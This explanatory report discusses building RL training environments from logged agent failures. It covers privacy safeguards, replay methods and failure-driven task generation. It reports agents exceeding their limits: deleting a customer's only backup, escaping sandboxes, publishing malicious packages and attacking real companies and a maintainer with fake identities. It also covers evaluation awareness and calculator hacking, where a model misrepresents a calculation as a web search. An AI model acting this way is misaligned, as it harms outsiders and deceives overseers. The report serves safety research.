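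Users may also not know which setting applies to them. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes how Anthropic used to train only on the conversations of users who had opted in, but then began training on users' conversations unless they opted out.

Consent also affects how long a log exists. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* says the company keeps conversations for five years if the user allows training, and for 30 days otherwise. If a customer who refused discovers a missing backup two months later, the record of its deletion may no longer exist. When a user clicks thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and separates the feedback from the user's ID before using it. The stored conversation excludes raw content from connected services, such as Google Drive, unless someone copied it into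 the conversation.

These rules keep the company from using some of its most useful records. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, though organizations can choose to share it. Servers and their backups mostly belong to businesses. If 30 of the 38 sessions came from business accounts that had not opted in, only eight would remain, and the failures in those might have different causes. One customer's consent also does not cover other people in the log. Solberg can agree to share her own words, but the patients whose folders the agent listed have not consented.

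### Removing identifiers

The next defence is to find names, addresses, account numbers and credentials, and delete them or replace them with placeholders. Software can do this for millions of records. OpenAI did it automatically before replaying about 1.3 million conversations from users who allowed such use, but it replayed them for testing and reported only aggregate results. Training adds the risk that a missed identifier ends up in the weights.

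*Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found that incomplete removal can even make memorization worse. The researchers added invented four-digit codes to bank customers' queries and fine-tuned models on them. The answer the model was trained to give always contained the code, while the query contained either the code or a placeholder, depending on the version of the data. After training, the researchers hid the code and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model assigned to each.

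If the code had been visible in the query, the model learned to copy it and remembered almost nothing. Even after 64 repetitions, the correct code typically ranked below about 4,350th, close to the 5,000th place expected by chance. If a placeholder had hidden the code, the model could produce it only by memorizing it, and the correct code typically ranked first after 16 repetitions.

A failure log could easily recreate the harmful version. In Solberg's session, the password appears in the configuration file and again in a command the agent typed. If the software removes it from the file but misses it in the command, fine-tuning on the agent's side of the session would teach the model to produce a password that no longer appears in its input. RL should carry less of this risk because the model trains on its own commands instead of the logged ones, but Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test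 RL.

Even perfect removal leaves a good deal of the record intact, as the middle column of this table shows.

| In the log | After removing identifiers | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Ingrid Solberg, who looks after the computers | A placeholder, "who looks after the computers" | Tom Reyes, a shop manager |
| A named dialysis clinic on a named island | "The dialysis clinic on the island" | A furniture shop in a large town |
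| An inspection on Monday | Unchanged | A stocktake on Friday |
| The database password | A placeholder | An invented password, the same everywhere it appears |
| Folders named after patients | Folders with placeholder names | Folders named after invented suppliers |
| A folder called "old_archives" that holds the only backup | Unchanged | A folder called "archive_2" that holds the only backup |

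Perhaps only a few islands have a dialysis clinic, and even fewer had one inspected on that Monday. If the inspection report is public, a single web search might lead to the clinic, and the clinic's website might name the person who runs its computers. Software that looks for names would not normally remove the word "dialysis".

Placeholders also make the record less useful. A script may break when a placeholder replaces a file path, and a model may learn that bracketed labels indicate a practice task.

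### Rewriting with invented people and data

Rewriting changes the whole setting but is meant to keep the cause of the failure. In the table's last column, a shop replaces the clinic and its patients. The shop has a full disk, a deadline, an agent with permission to delete anything and a folder whose name doesn't reveal that it holds the backup. Invented details can be kept consistent throughout the session, which avoids the mismatch between query and answer that Schwarzschild and colleagues found so harmful.

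The main drawback is that someone has to decide which details caused the failure, and they may be wrong. For example, if the agent deleted the backup because it was hurrying to help waiting patients, moving the scene to a furniture shop removes that pressure. The company can check by running the old model on both versions. If the model deletes the backup in 30% of runs of the original and 2% of runs of the rewrite, the rewrite has lost something that contributed to the failure. The company has to keep the original session until it has done this check.

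Rewriting also doesn't guarantee privacy, because the model that does it may carry over an unusual phrase or a distinctive sequence of events. An inexpensive test would be to give each rewritten session to an agent like the one Lermen and colleagues built and see whether it can name the customer. It would be reassuring if the agent failed, but next year's agents will be better at identifying people, and the environment may still be in use then.

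### Synthetic text with differential privacy

*Differential privacy* puts a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect what a procedure produces. Let *M* be a procedure with some randomness in it that takes a set of records and produces synthetic text. It is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for any two sets of records *D* and *D*′ that differ only by the addition or removal of one record, and for any set *S* of possible outputs,

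Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(*ε*) × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

where exp(*ε*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *ε*. A smaller *ε* gives more privacy, and *δ* is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails.

With *ε* = 1 and *δ* = 0, Solberg's record can make any given output at most 2.7 times as likely. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that her record is in the set could be at most 73% sure after seeing the synthetic text. With *ε* = 2 the limit is 88%, and with *ε* = 8 it is 99.97%, which guarantees very little.

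To produce such text, the company could train a generator on the sessions while capping each session's influence on every weight update and adding random noise to the update. It could then sample new sessions from the generator. Any environment built from those samples keeps the guarantee, as long as nobody goes back to the original sessions for more detail.

Szep and colleagues tested this kind of noisy training for fine-tuning, but not for generating synthetic text or for RL. With *ε* between 2 and 8, it cut one measure of leaked names by over 60% on a set of hospital discharge summaries, more than any other method they tried. So the noise can help in practice even where the formal guarantee is weak. But training was unstable, and results varied considerably between runs.

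They also had 26,306 summaries, while the company has 38 sessions. Adding enough noise to hide any one of the 38 would probably obscure most of what they have in common, so the company might do better to release counts. Suppose it sorts the sessions by the four types of error that Ezell and colleagues distinguish, and finds 21 errors of observation, 9 of understanding, 6 of decision-making and 2 of action execution. Adding or removing one session changes one of these counts by one. The company can meet the definition, with *δ* = 0, by adding noise to each count from a Laplace distribution (a bell-like curve with a sharp peak) of scale 1/*ε*. With *ε* = 1, the noise moves each count by one on average, so the published figures might be 22, 8, 6 and 3. A language model that has never seen the sessions could then invent tasks in roughly those proportions.

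This protects customers well, but it discards every detail outside the four categories, including the misleading folder name. Such details are the main reason to use real failures instead of invented tasks. The guarantee also applies per session rather than per customer, so if Solberg's clinic accounted for five of the 38 sessions, the clinic's effective *ε* would be five times as large.

For the disk failure, rewriting seems the best compromise because it keeps the details that matter, and 38 sessions are few enough for the company to check by hand. Differential privacy is more attractive when a failure has thousands of examples and no single one matters much.

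### Duties under EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person, including people who appear in someone else's session. Whether a record is anonymous depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify the person, given the cost and available technology. When an attempt to identify someone costs $1 to $4, the company can hardly call Solberg's record anonymous just because it removed the names.

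The company therefore needs a legal basis for training on the record, such as consent or a legitimate interest. To rely on a legitimate interest, it must show that its purpose requires the data and isn't outweighed by the person's own interests. If the furniture-shop version would teach the model just as much, the company will struggle to show that it needed the original. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that would expressly recognize AI development as a possible legitimate interest, so the company should check their status before relying on this basis. Using the patients' folders also requires a specific exception, such as explicit consent, because the GDPR otherwise prohibits the use of health data.

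A company's responsibility for personal data also depends on its role. A *processor* handles the data on a customer's behalf and under the customer's instructions. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes the company as having this role in some of its commercial work. If a processor decides to train its own models on a customer's logs, it becomes responsible for that use in its own right.

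People can ask a company to erase their data if, for example, they withdraw the consent the company relied on, or if they object and the company has no overriding reason to keep using the data. Before training, the company can comply by deleting the log, the environment and all its variants, if it has kept a list linking each environment to its source. Separating records from user IDs, as Anthropic does with feedback, reduces the exposure of users' data to staff but makes such a list harder to keep.

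Erasing a person's data is much harder after training. Anthropic points out that models do not store text like a database, which limits its ability to find one person's information when asked. It offers to investigate when Claude reveals someone's personal data, and it may decline a request when it has a lawful reason. Barbero and colleagues showed that a model can still reproduce training text, even though nobody can look Solberg up in its weights.

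The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood of obtaining anyone's data from it, whether by direct extraction or through ordinary queries. If a company developed a model unlawfully, regulators can order it to delete the training data or, in some cases, the model itself.

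Retraining without the record would be the surest way to remove it, but few companies would do that for one customer. Szep and colleagues also tested *unlearning*, in which further training makes the model less likely to produce chosen pieces of text. It reduced leaks more consistently than differential privacy did, but the results depended heavily on the quality and size of the set of names they used. To use unlearning on the details Solberg had asked it to erase, the company would have to keep them until the training was finished. If the company had trained only on the furniture-shop version, her request would mainly concern the original log, which it could delete.

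## Rebuilding the situation in which the failure happened

The furniture-shop version of Ingrid Solberg's session is still only text. To turn it into an RL environment, the company has to choose when a new model takes over from the logged agent and give that model a server to work on.

### Choosing the starting point

A new model can take over at any point in the old trajectory. If it starts from the customer's request, it makes all its own choices, but the failure may be too rare to train on, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts in which the failure never happens. Suppose the current model deletes the backup in 2% of runs that start from the request and in 30% of runs that start just before the deletion. A group of eight attempts would include a deletion only about 15% of the time when started from the request, but about 94% of the time when started from the later point.

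Long runs are another reason to start the environment late in the run. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents took roughly 10 to 34 hours each, and the most serious one included almost 1,900 actions. Few developers would want to repeat a whole run thousands of times to train a model on one decision.

But a late start gives the model a history in which things have already gone wrong, and models tend to continue what they have been doing. Anthropic measured this by taking the log of its most serious incident and adding a message that limited Claude Mythos 5 to the systems named in its task. Without the message, the model never stopped. When the message came last in its history, it stopped in 90% of replays. It stopped in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the message, and in 40% when three turns did.

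A model that always starts late would usefully practise abandoning a bad plan but would get no practice at avoiding one. It therefore seems best to cut the trajectory shortly before the agent commits to the plan. Finding that point takes some trial and error. In the same log, Mythos 5 acted outside its sandbox (the sealed area it was supposed to stay in) in roughly 74% to 89% of replays from action 58, but in only about 45% of replays from action 67.

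### Three ways to restore the world

After the cut, the environment has to return a result for every command the model runs. The easiest source is the log. If the model repeats a command that the old agent ran, the environment can return the recorded output, which is sure to be realistic. This stops working as soon as the model tries something new, such as looking for another copy of the archives.

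A restored copy of the files and services can respond to new commands, not just those in the log. The model works in a sealed container where its commands actually run, so a deleted file stays deleted. Such a copy is hard to get because customers' logs rarely come with one.

The remaining option is *tool simulation*, in which a language model reads the history and invents the output a command would have produced. It can simulate any service, including one that no longer exists, but it can also contradict itself, for example by listing a file the agent deleted ten minutes earlier.

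Williams and colleagues combined all three in a test on about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI's own employees, who were using its coding agent Codex. Running the new model on live systems was out of the question, because it might have done the very damage the test was meant to predict. The researchers used a simulator with four aids:

- **The original trajectory.** The simulator could repeat recorded results and adapt them for similar commands. It could also reproduce dropped connections and other faults, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave.
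- **The code as it stood at the time.** The simulator had a copy in a container, including untracked files, and could run any command there that needed no outside connection.
- **A database of past tool calls.** Results from other sessions showed what a given tool's output normally looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator could look up what a request would probably have returned, without changing anything.

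A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw the shared history followed by two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had all four.

This is a strong result for testing, but it has limits. The simulator was also GPT-5.4, and the researchers had tuned both its prompts and the judge's over eight rounds, so a different judge might notice more. They used only sessions for which they had the complete state of the code, which a company working from customers' logs would usually lack.

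Training would also require a more consistent simulator than testing does. Suppose the model deletes the folder in two attempts without looking for another copy. If the simulator later invents another copy in only one of them, the same careless act could score 1 in one attempt and 0 in the other, and training would reward luck. A model in training might also discover that the simulator reports success for almost any confident command, including a restore from a backup that never existed.

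### OpenAI's deployment simulation

The largest published replay of ordinary use is also by Williams and colleagues, who call their method *deployment simulation*. OpenAI uses it to predict how a model will behave after release. It is a testing method, and the researchers did not train a model on the replayed conversations. It has five steps:

1. Sample recent conversations with the current model at random, and cut each one just after a user's message.
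2. Have the unreleased model write the next response.
3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet listed.
4. Fix a grader for each known kind of misbehaviour, measure how often it occurs, and use that rate as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The roughly 1.3 million conversations came from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI left out conversations from its business service and its coding agent, and any with an attached file, so the study covers few failures like a deleted backup.

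The researchers compared deployment simulation with one of OpenAI's existing tests, made up of prompts chosen because they had caused earlier models to misbehave. They looked at 13 cases in which the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Deployment simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), while the chosen prompts did so in 7 (54%), about the same as chance. A collection of logged failures is also a set of chosen prompts, so a developer who trains on one should not also use it to judge how often the new model will fail.

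For GPT-5.4, the researchers also used a stronger baseline, in which they assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Deployment simulation was more accurate than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories but not on average, contrary to the researchers' preregistered hypothesis. Many of the rates had barely changed, but among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate in 8.

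Its least accurate forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model presents a calculation as a web search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find out where such errors came from, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations that users had already had with GPT-5.4. Write *r*(5.4 → 5.2) for the rate of a misbehaviour when GPT-5.4 continues conversations with GPT-5.2, *r*(5.4 → 5.4) for the rate when it continues its own, and *r*(5.4) for the rate in real use. Then

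*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4)]

or, in words, total error = prefix error × environment error. The prefix error comes from using conversations with an older model. The environment error comes from differences between the replay system and the real product.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a mismatch between the replay software and the product's software, which they have since fixed. If such a mismatch can hide most cases of a known failure from a test, it could also leave a training environment with very few cases to train on.

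### Replaying the security incidents

Replaying an agent's actions over many hours is harder than replaying a single chat response. The most detailed attempts concern security incidents from 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the four incidents that Anthropic's search found. All four happened during *capture-the-flag* exercises, where a model has to break into a practice target and retrieve hidden data. The instructions wrongly stated that the models had no internet access.

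Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside computers installed, and it used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as its fictional target's. After the exercise shut down an internal research model's target, the model broke into neighbouring systems and stopped when it recognized a real company. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to quit, but the quit command didn't work, and the model then broke into a third party's machine.

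Anthropic studied the first three by *resampling*, which means rerunning a model from a point in the log, often after editing the evidence it was given.

| Model | What Anthropic counted | Edit to the log | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Actions outside the sandbox | Signs that the internet was real | About 45% | About 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Actions against the real company | A record showing that the business was years old | 69% | 67% |
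| Claude Opus 4.7 | Actions against the real company | A notice that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Actions against the real company | An operator's note that prohibited access | 69% | 0% |
| Internal research model | Backing away from the real company | A fictitious company name | 5.5% | 0% |

With the signs of a real internet, Mythos 5 acknowledged in its reasoning that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it acted outside the sandbox just as often. Telling it bluntly that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

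Edits like these show a developer which details a rebuilt task has to preserve. Opus 4.7's behavior depended on whether anyone had permitted the attack, so a practice task about whether the company was real would focus on the wrong detail. The option to quit can matter just as much. When Anthropic told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model quit every time within four turns of losing its target. A rebuilt task that offers this option might never reproduce the failure, but removing it would leave the model no honest way to succeed.

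The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, had a similar incident in July 2026. AISI had deliberately given agents internet access for a security exercise, and in 10 of 122 runs they took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that nine of those 10 runs were by Mythos 5, which made 43 runs in total. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

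In October, AISI published its replay of that run in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The replay started just before the model submitted the code. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, or that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. In separate runs, they instead asked the model about the maintainer.

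After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But with all 16 edits, it still attacked in every replay. Even when the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Five of the other six models in the experiment also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would do harm. A practice task that only asks a model what it ought to do could therefore miss this failure completely, so the task has to put the model in a position to act.

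### When the log comes from an older model

For chat, old logs seem to work reasonably well. Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts for the GPT-5 series based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent conversations. The user's messages do much to define the task, and a newer model can answer them as well as an older one could.

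An agent's log consists largely of the agent's own choices. A better model might have inspected the archive folder at the start and never reached the situation in the log. If it starts there anyway, it may notice the danger at once and avoid the deletion in every attempt. The model then learns nothing, even though it might still delete a backup after a series of its own choices.

Two experiments with Claude Opus 5 give little reason to trust a replay from another model's log as a measure of how a new agent would behave. Anthropic ran single-turn replays from the point where Mythos 5 committed to the malicious package, and Opus 5 declined to continue in all of them. But when Anthropic built a similar scenario from scratch, Opus 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 31% of runs. AISI found the opposite pattern. Opus 5 frequently continued the attack from Mythos 5's summary, but it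 tried to deliver malicious code in only 1% of runs in AISI's newly built scenarios. These are not clean comparisons, because the newly built scenarios differ from the original incidents in many ways.

In Anthropic's rebuilt scenario, the only solution was outside the permitted systems, and an AI auditor simulated everything the model could reach. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and the newer Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The auditor was trying to bring out misbehaviour, so all three figures are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment. In AISI's set of 100 simulated security exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none.

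Anthropic also built ordinary coding, data and server-maintenance tasks, which are closer to the disk case. A model could not complete them without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Mythos 5 attempted this in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

If every model behaves well in a rebuilt scenario, the scenario might be a poor copy of the original. Anthropic had a way to check this when it rebuilt part of the Hugging Face break-in. None of its production models carried out the attack, but an experimental model that it had trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs, so the scenario could produce the failure.

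Anthropic and AISI used all these scenarios to test models. Anthropic found that adding alignment environments to RL reduced biased reasoning, but it does not describe those environments as rebuilt incidents.

If a logged history came from an older model, a company can run its current model from the customer's original request, keep the runs that end in a deletion, and cut each one off just before the deletion. The history then consists of the current model's own choices. If the model fails in 2% of runs, each usable failure takes about 50 runs, and the company would have to repeat the process as the model improves.

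### When the model calls the scene a simulation

A model may behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested, a problem known as *evaluation awareness*. OpenAI's chat replays largely avoid this. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways, using conversations and tests in which GPT-5.2 wrote the responses.

| Measure | Real use | Replayed conversations | Tests for scheming | Tests for reward hacking |
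|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, calls the run a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| The model reasons about how it is being overseen | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

The replays look like real use because almost everything in them is real. A rebuilt agent environment contains invented files, services and people, and models often notice. In AISI's 100 exercises, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the other models in fewer than 10%. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replay of the original incident because it was so aware of the simulation.

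Harmful runs in a rebuilt scenario are hard to interpret. Anthropic reviewed the runs of its rebuilt scenario in which a model did severe harm, and in every one the model believed that something was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. The same kind of conclusion was false and unsupported by the evidence during the real incident, but it was true in the rebuilt version. A harmful run in the rebuilt version could therefore come from a model that would talk itself into attacking real people, or from one that correctly worked out that no real people were involved, so the measured rates of harm may be too high.

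The measured rates may also be too low if a model detects that its behavior is being tested and behaves well for that reason. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in only 2% of AISI's runs. Newer Anthropic models mentioned this much more often, and they also attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

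They nevertheless recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, whatever the model says about its surroundings, because models have also called real systems simulated. That seems right for testing, but a fake environment causes a different problem in training. If an agent has correctly concluded that a server holds nobody's data, then deleting a folder on it harms no one, and losing reward for the deletion may teach the agent very little about servers that do hold people's data.

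### Rebuilding the furniture shop's server

The disk case is easier to rebuild than the security incidents, because most of what matters fits on one machine. In the rewritten session, the shop manager Tom Reyes asks for more disk space before Friday's stocktake. The old agent lists the largest files, describes the folder "archive_2" as old archives, and deletes it. The company should cut the session off before that description, so that a new model doesn't start with the mistaken judgement already made.

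The company needs a real file system, which it can build in a container whose disk is almost full, so that deleting files frees space and is permanent. The agent should have permission to delete anything, as it did in the log. The folder must hold a working copy of the shop's database, and a careful agent must be able to discover this, perhaps from a script elsewhere on the server that writes to the folder every night. Without such a clue, investigating doesn't help the agent, and only chance separates good attempts from bad ones. The server also needs enough disposable files to solve Reyes's problem, or the task has no legitimate solution.

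The company also has to decide whether another copy of the backup existed. If it decides there was none, it should record that before training starts and apply it to every attempt.

Much of the rest can be fake. The database can hold invented furniture orders and supplier names, and most of the large files can be filled with meaningless data of the right size. The shop's cloud storage can be a tool simulation, provided the simulator has the company's written facts and always reports the account as empty. Another language model can play Reyes, instructed that he needs the space by Friday and doesn't know what is in "archive_2". An agent that asks him about the folder should therefore learn that it has to look for itself.

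The fake parts still need care. If every file on the server has the same creation date, the agent has good reason to think the furniture shop isn't real. The dates should span several years, with a new backup every night until the day before Reyes's request.

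## Turning one failure into many different tasks

The furniture-shop server is a single environment, which a model might attempt thousands of times. The model could learn to check what a folder holds before deleting it, but it would score just as well if it learned to leave "archive_2" alone or to open the nightly script first. Neither of those habits would help the next customer, whose backup has a different name and no such script.

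More attempts at the same task do little about this, but more kinds of task seem to help. *RLVE* (2025) reports that four models did better on 50 environments kept out of training when they trained on larger collections of reasoning environments. More problems from the same environments were not enough. *Agent-World* (2026) reports similar results for agents, whose average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with about 2,000, though the gains were smaller after the first 500. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026) compared 849 trained models and found that, as training data grows, more varied tools and databases help more than a larger number of tasks.

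All three studies measured ability rather than restraint, so they are good evidence that variety helps in general, but they don't show how many variants it takes to remove a careless habit.

### What to vary

The disk task can change in at least four ways, and each change removes a different shortcut.

| What changes | Example | Shortcut it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Surface details | A law firm's server, where the backup folder is called "exports_old" | Avoiding one folder name |
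| Tools | A cloud storage console instead of a command line | Avoiding one delete command |
| Temptation | Tom Reyes insists that the folder is junk, or the disk will be full within the hour | Being careful only when nobody is in a hurry |
| Permission | A second, tested copy of the backup exists, and Reyes has approved the deletion | Refusing to delete anything that looks like an archive |

Surface details are the easiest to change, but changing them alone probably teaches an agent the least. A language model can set the same task in 200 invented businesses in an afternoon, but an agent that had only learned to avoid one command would pass all 200 versions.

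Permission is the easiest to forget because the agent should have held back in every logged deletion. Practice on those cases alone rewards never deleting anything. The opposite mistake is also possible. Kang and colleagues found that their model gave up when a simulated phone's low-battery mode blocked the wifi, so they trained it to turn that mode off and try again. The phone's owner would probably approve. But a model that practises only on cases like this may learn to remove whatever blocks it, which is roughly what the agents in the 2026 security incidents did.

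### From repeated failures to practice tasks

Kang and colleagues' system, TRACE, automates the whole process, from comparing runs to training the model. The agent first attempts the tasks of a benchmark, and a second language model compares the failed runs with the successful ones. This analyst draws up a fixed list of skills. For every run and every skill, it then records whether the task needed the skill and, if so, whether the agent used it. From these labels TRACE calculates two error rates for each skill *c*, one for failed runs (ER⁻) and one for successful runs (ER⁺):

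ER⁻(*c*) = failed runs that needed *c* but lacked it / failed runs that needed *c*

ER⁺(*c*) = successful runs that needed *c* but lacked it / successful runs that needed *c*

gap(*c*) = ER⁻(*c*) − ER⁺(*c*)

coverage(*c*) = failed runs that needed *c* but lacked it / all failed runs

TRACE keeps a skill if its gap is at least 0.20 and its coverage is at least 0.10.

Suppose an agent has 100 failed runs. 80 of them needed a certain skill, and the skill was missing in 36 of those 80. It was missing in 16 of the 160 successful runs that needed it. The error rate is 36/80 = 0.45 for the failed runs and 16/160 = 0.10 for the successful ones, so the gap is 0.35. The coverage is 36/100 = 0.36. The skill passes both thresholds, so TRACE keeps it.

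Kang and colleagues define a skill as something a run cannot succeed without, but in practice the analyst makes mistakes, and some skills help without being essential. This can explain the 16 successful runs. Subtracting ER⁺ filters out "skills" that are missing about equally often whether or not the agent succeeds. Kang and colleagues also repeated the labelling and kept only the skills that came up consistently. On the customer-service benchmark, three skills appeared in all ten repetitions and a fourth in eight.

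One of the four, checking preconditions, is close to the skill missing in the disk case. For example, a customer asks to cancel a cheap flight that the airline's rules don't let them cancel. The booking software would accept the cancellation anyway, and the agent cancels without checking the rules.

For each skill it keeps, TRACE has a language model write a program that generates practice tasks. The program takes a random number, called a seed, and produces a customer, a set of records and a request that the agent can handle only by using the skill. The tools work as they do in the benchmark. Different seeds must produce situations that differ in more than names and figures, so that the agent cannot memorize them. TRACE also tells the language model to aim for tasks that the agent solves about 30% to 60% of the time before training, so that the agent's scores vary.

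TRACE then trains a separate *adapter* for each skill with RL. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, here about 5% of the size of the model, whose original weights stay unchanged. Another component learns to choose one adapter for each piece of text the model processes. On the customer-service benchmark, the separate adapters reached 48.2%, compared with 40.9% for a single adapter trained on all the skills together.

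The table gives the success rates on both benchmarks for two models.

| Benchmark | Model | Before training | Best competing method | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (τ²-Bench) | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 32.9% | 39.6% | 48.2% |
| Customer service (τ²-Bench) | Qwen3.6-27B | 50.0% | 53.7% | 59.1% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 26.0% | 32.6% | 41.0% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | Qwen3.6-27B | 68.0% | 70.4% | 73.2% |

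The software results are a cleaner test than the customer service results, because Kang and colleagues looked for failures in a separate set of software tasks from the ones they used for scoring. They describe no such separation for customer service, where they scored the model on all 164 tasks. The practice tasks used invented customers and records, so the model didn't train on the test tasks, but TRACE may have chosen which skills to train to suit the test.

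TRACE's failures all came from benchmarks, and live logs are harder to use with this method. If 5% of the company's 2 million sessions failed, the 38 deletions it found would make up 0.04% of the failures, far below the 10% that TRACE requires. The coverage threshold can therefore exclude rare failures even when they are serious. The company could avoid this by comparing only sessions in which a customer asked for disk space.

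The gap is a harder problem. In 21 of the 38 failed sessions the agent never looked inside the folder, which gives an error rate of 0.55. But agents probably skip this check in many successful sessions too, without doing harm because the folder really is rubbish. If they skip it in 45% of successful sessions, the gap is only 0.10, and TRACE would discard the habit the company wants to teach. Comparing failures with successes works well only when a missing skill usually leads to failure.

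### Tasks that change with the model

TRACE chooses its skills once, before training begins, whereas *SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) keeps producing new tasks while the model trains. After each group of eight attempts, the number that succeeded determines what SENTINEL builds next.

If the model succeeds all eight times, the system writes a harder version that keeps the same rule but makes the mistake more tempting. For example, after the model learned to calculate the interest rate on a savings account, the next task involved a customer whose balance fell below a threshold for half the month but who insisted on the full rate. If the model never succeeds, the system finds the step where the model goes wrong and builds an easier task around that step alone. If the model succeeds only sometimes, the system groups its failures by shared mistake and writes new situations that invite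 the same mistake. The system also occasionally writes tasks about rules that no existing task covers.

In one banking task, a customer with three accounts asked the agent to check a month of cash machine fees, and the agent passed one attempt in eight because it stopped before finding every error. Wang and colleagues' system built a new task in which the customer points out one obvious error, which could lead the agent to correct that one and stop. After training on the new task, the model passed five and then four of eight attempts at the original. It later passed only two, having begun to make a different mistake.

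The final models did modestly better than models trained by RL on the original tasks alone, by 2.5 to 5 percentage points in four comparisons. The test sets held only 20 or 40 tasks each, so the differences amount to three to six extra successful runs. Wang and colleagues also reported whichever version of each model scored best on the test tasks, which inflates the results for both methods. The evidence about the training process is stronger. In airline customer service, 73% of the groups of attempts at generated tasks contained both successes and failures, compared with 45% for the original tasks. When the researchers removed the diagnosis and asked only for similar, easier or harder tasks, the advantage over ordinary RL disappeared in banking.

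In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) reproduced types of failure from existing settings in hundreds of new ones. They ran agents on nine public benchmarks, collected 24,510 error messages from tools and sorted them into eight groups, such as unavailable servers, refused permissions and timeouts. They then built 557 environments modelled on widely used online services and replaced some of the tools' real results with errors from those groups.

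The training focused on recovery. An analyst model found the first mistake in each failed run, and Dong and colleagues restored the environment to the moment just before it. They had the model continue from there with a written hint, kept the successful continuations, and fine-tuned the model on them with the hint removed. They then trained it with RL, running a quarter of the attempts in environments with faulty tools. The model's score on a separate benchmark of unreliable tools and confusing users rose from 12.3% to 29.1%. The training had not included that benchmark's kinds of fault, so the improvement extended beyond the specific errors the model had trained on.

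| | TRACE | SENTINEL | Agent-Reflex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the failures | Benchmark runs before training | The model's own attempts during training | Tool errors from nine benchmarks |
| What stays the same | The missing skill | The rule that the agent broke | The type of tool error |
| What changes | Customers, records and requests | Customers, records and the temptation | The whole environment |

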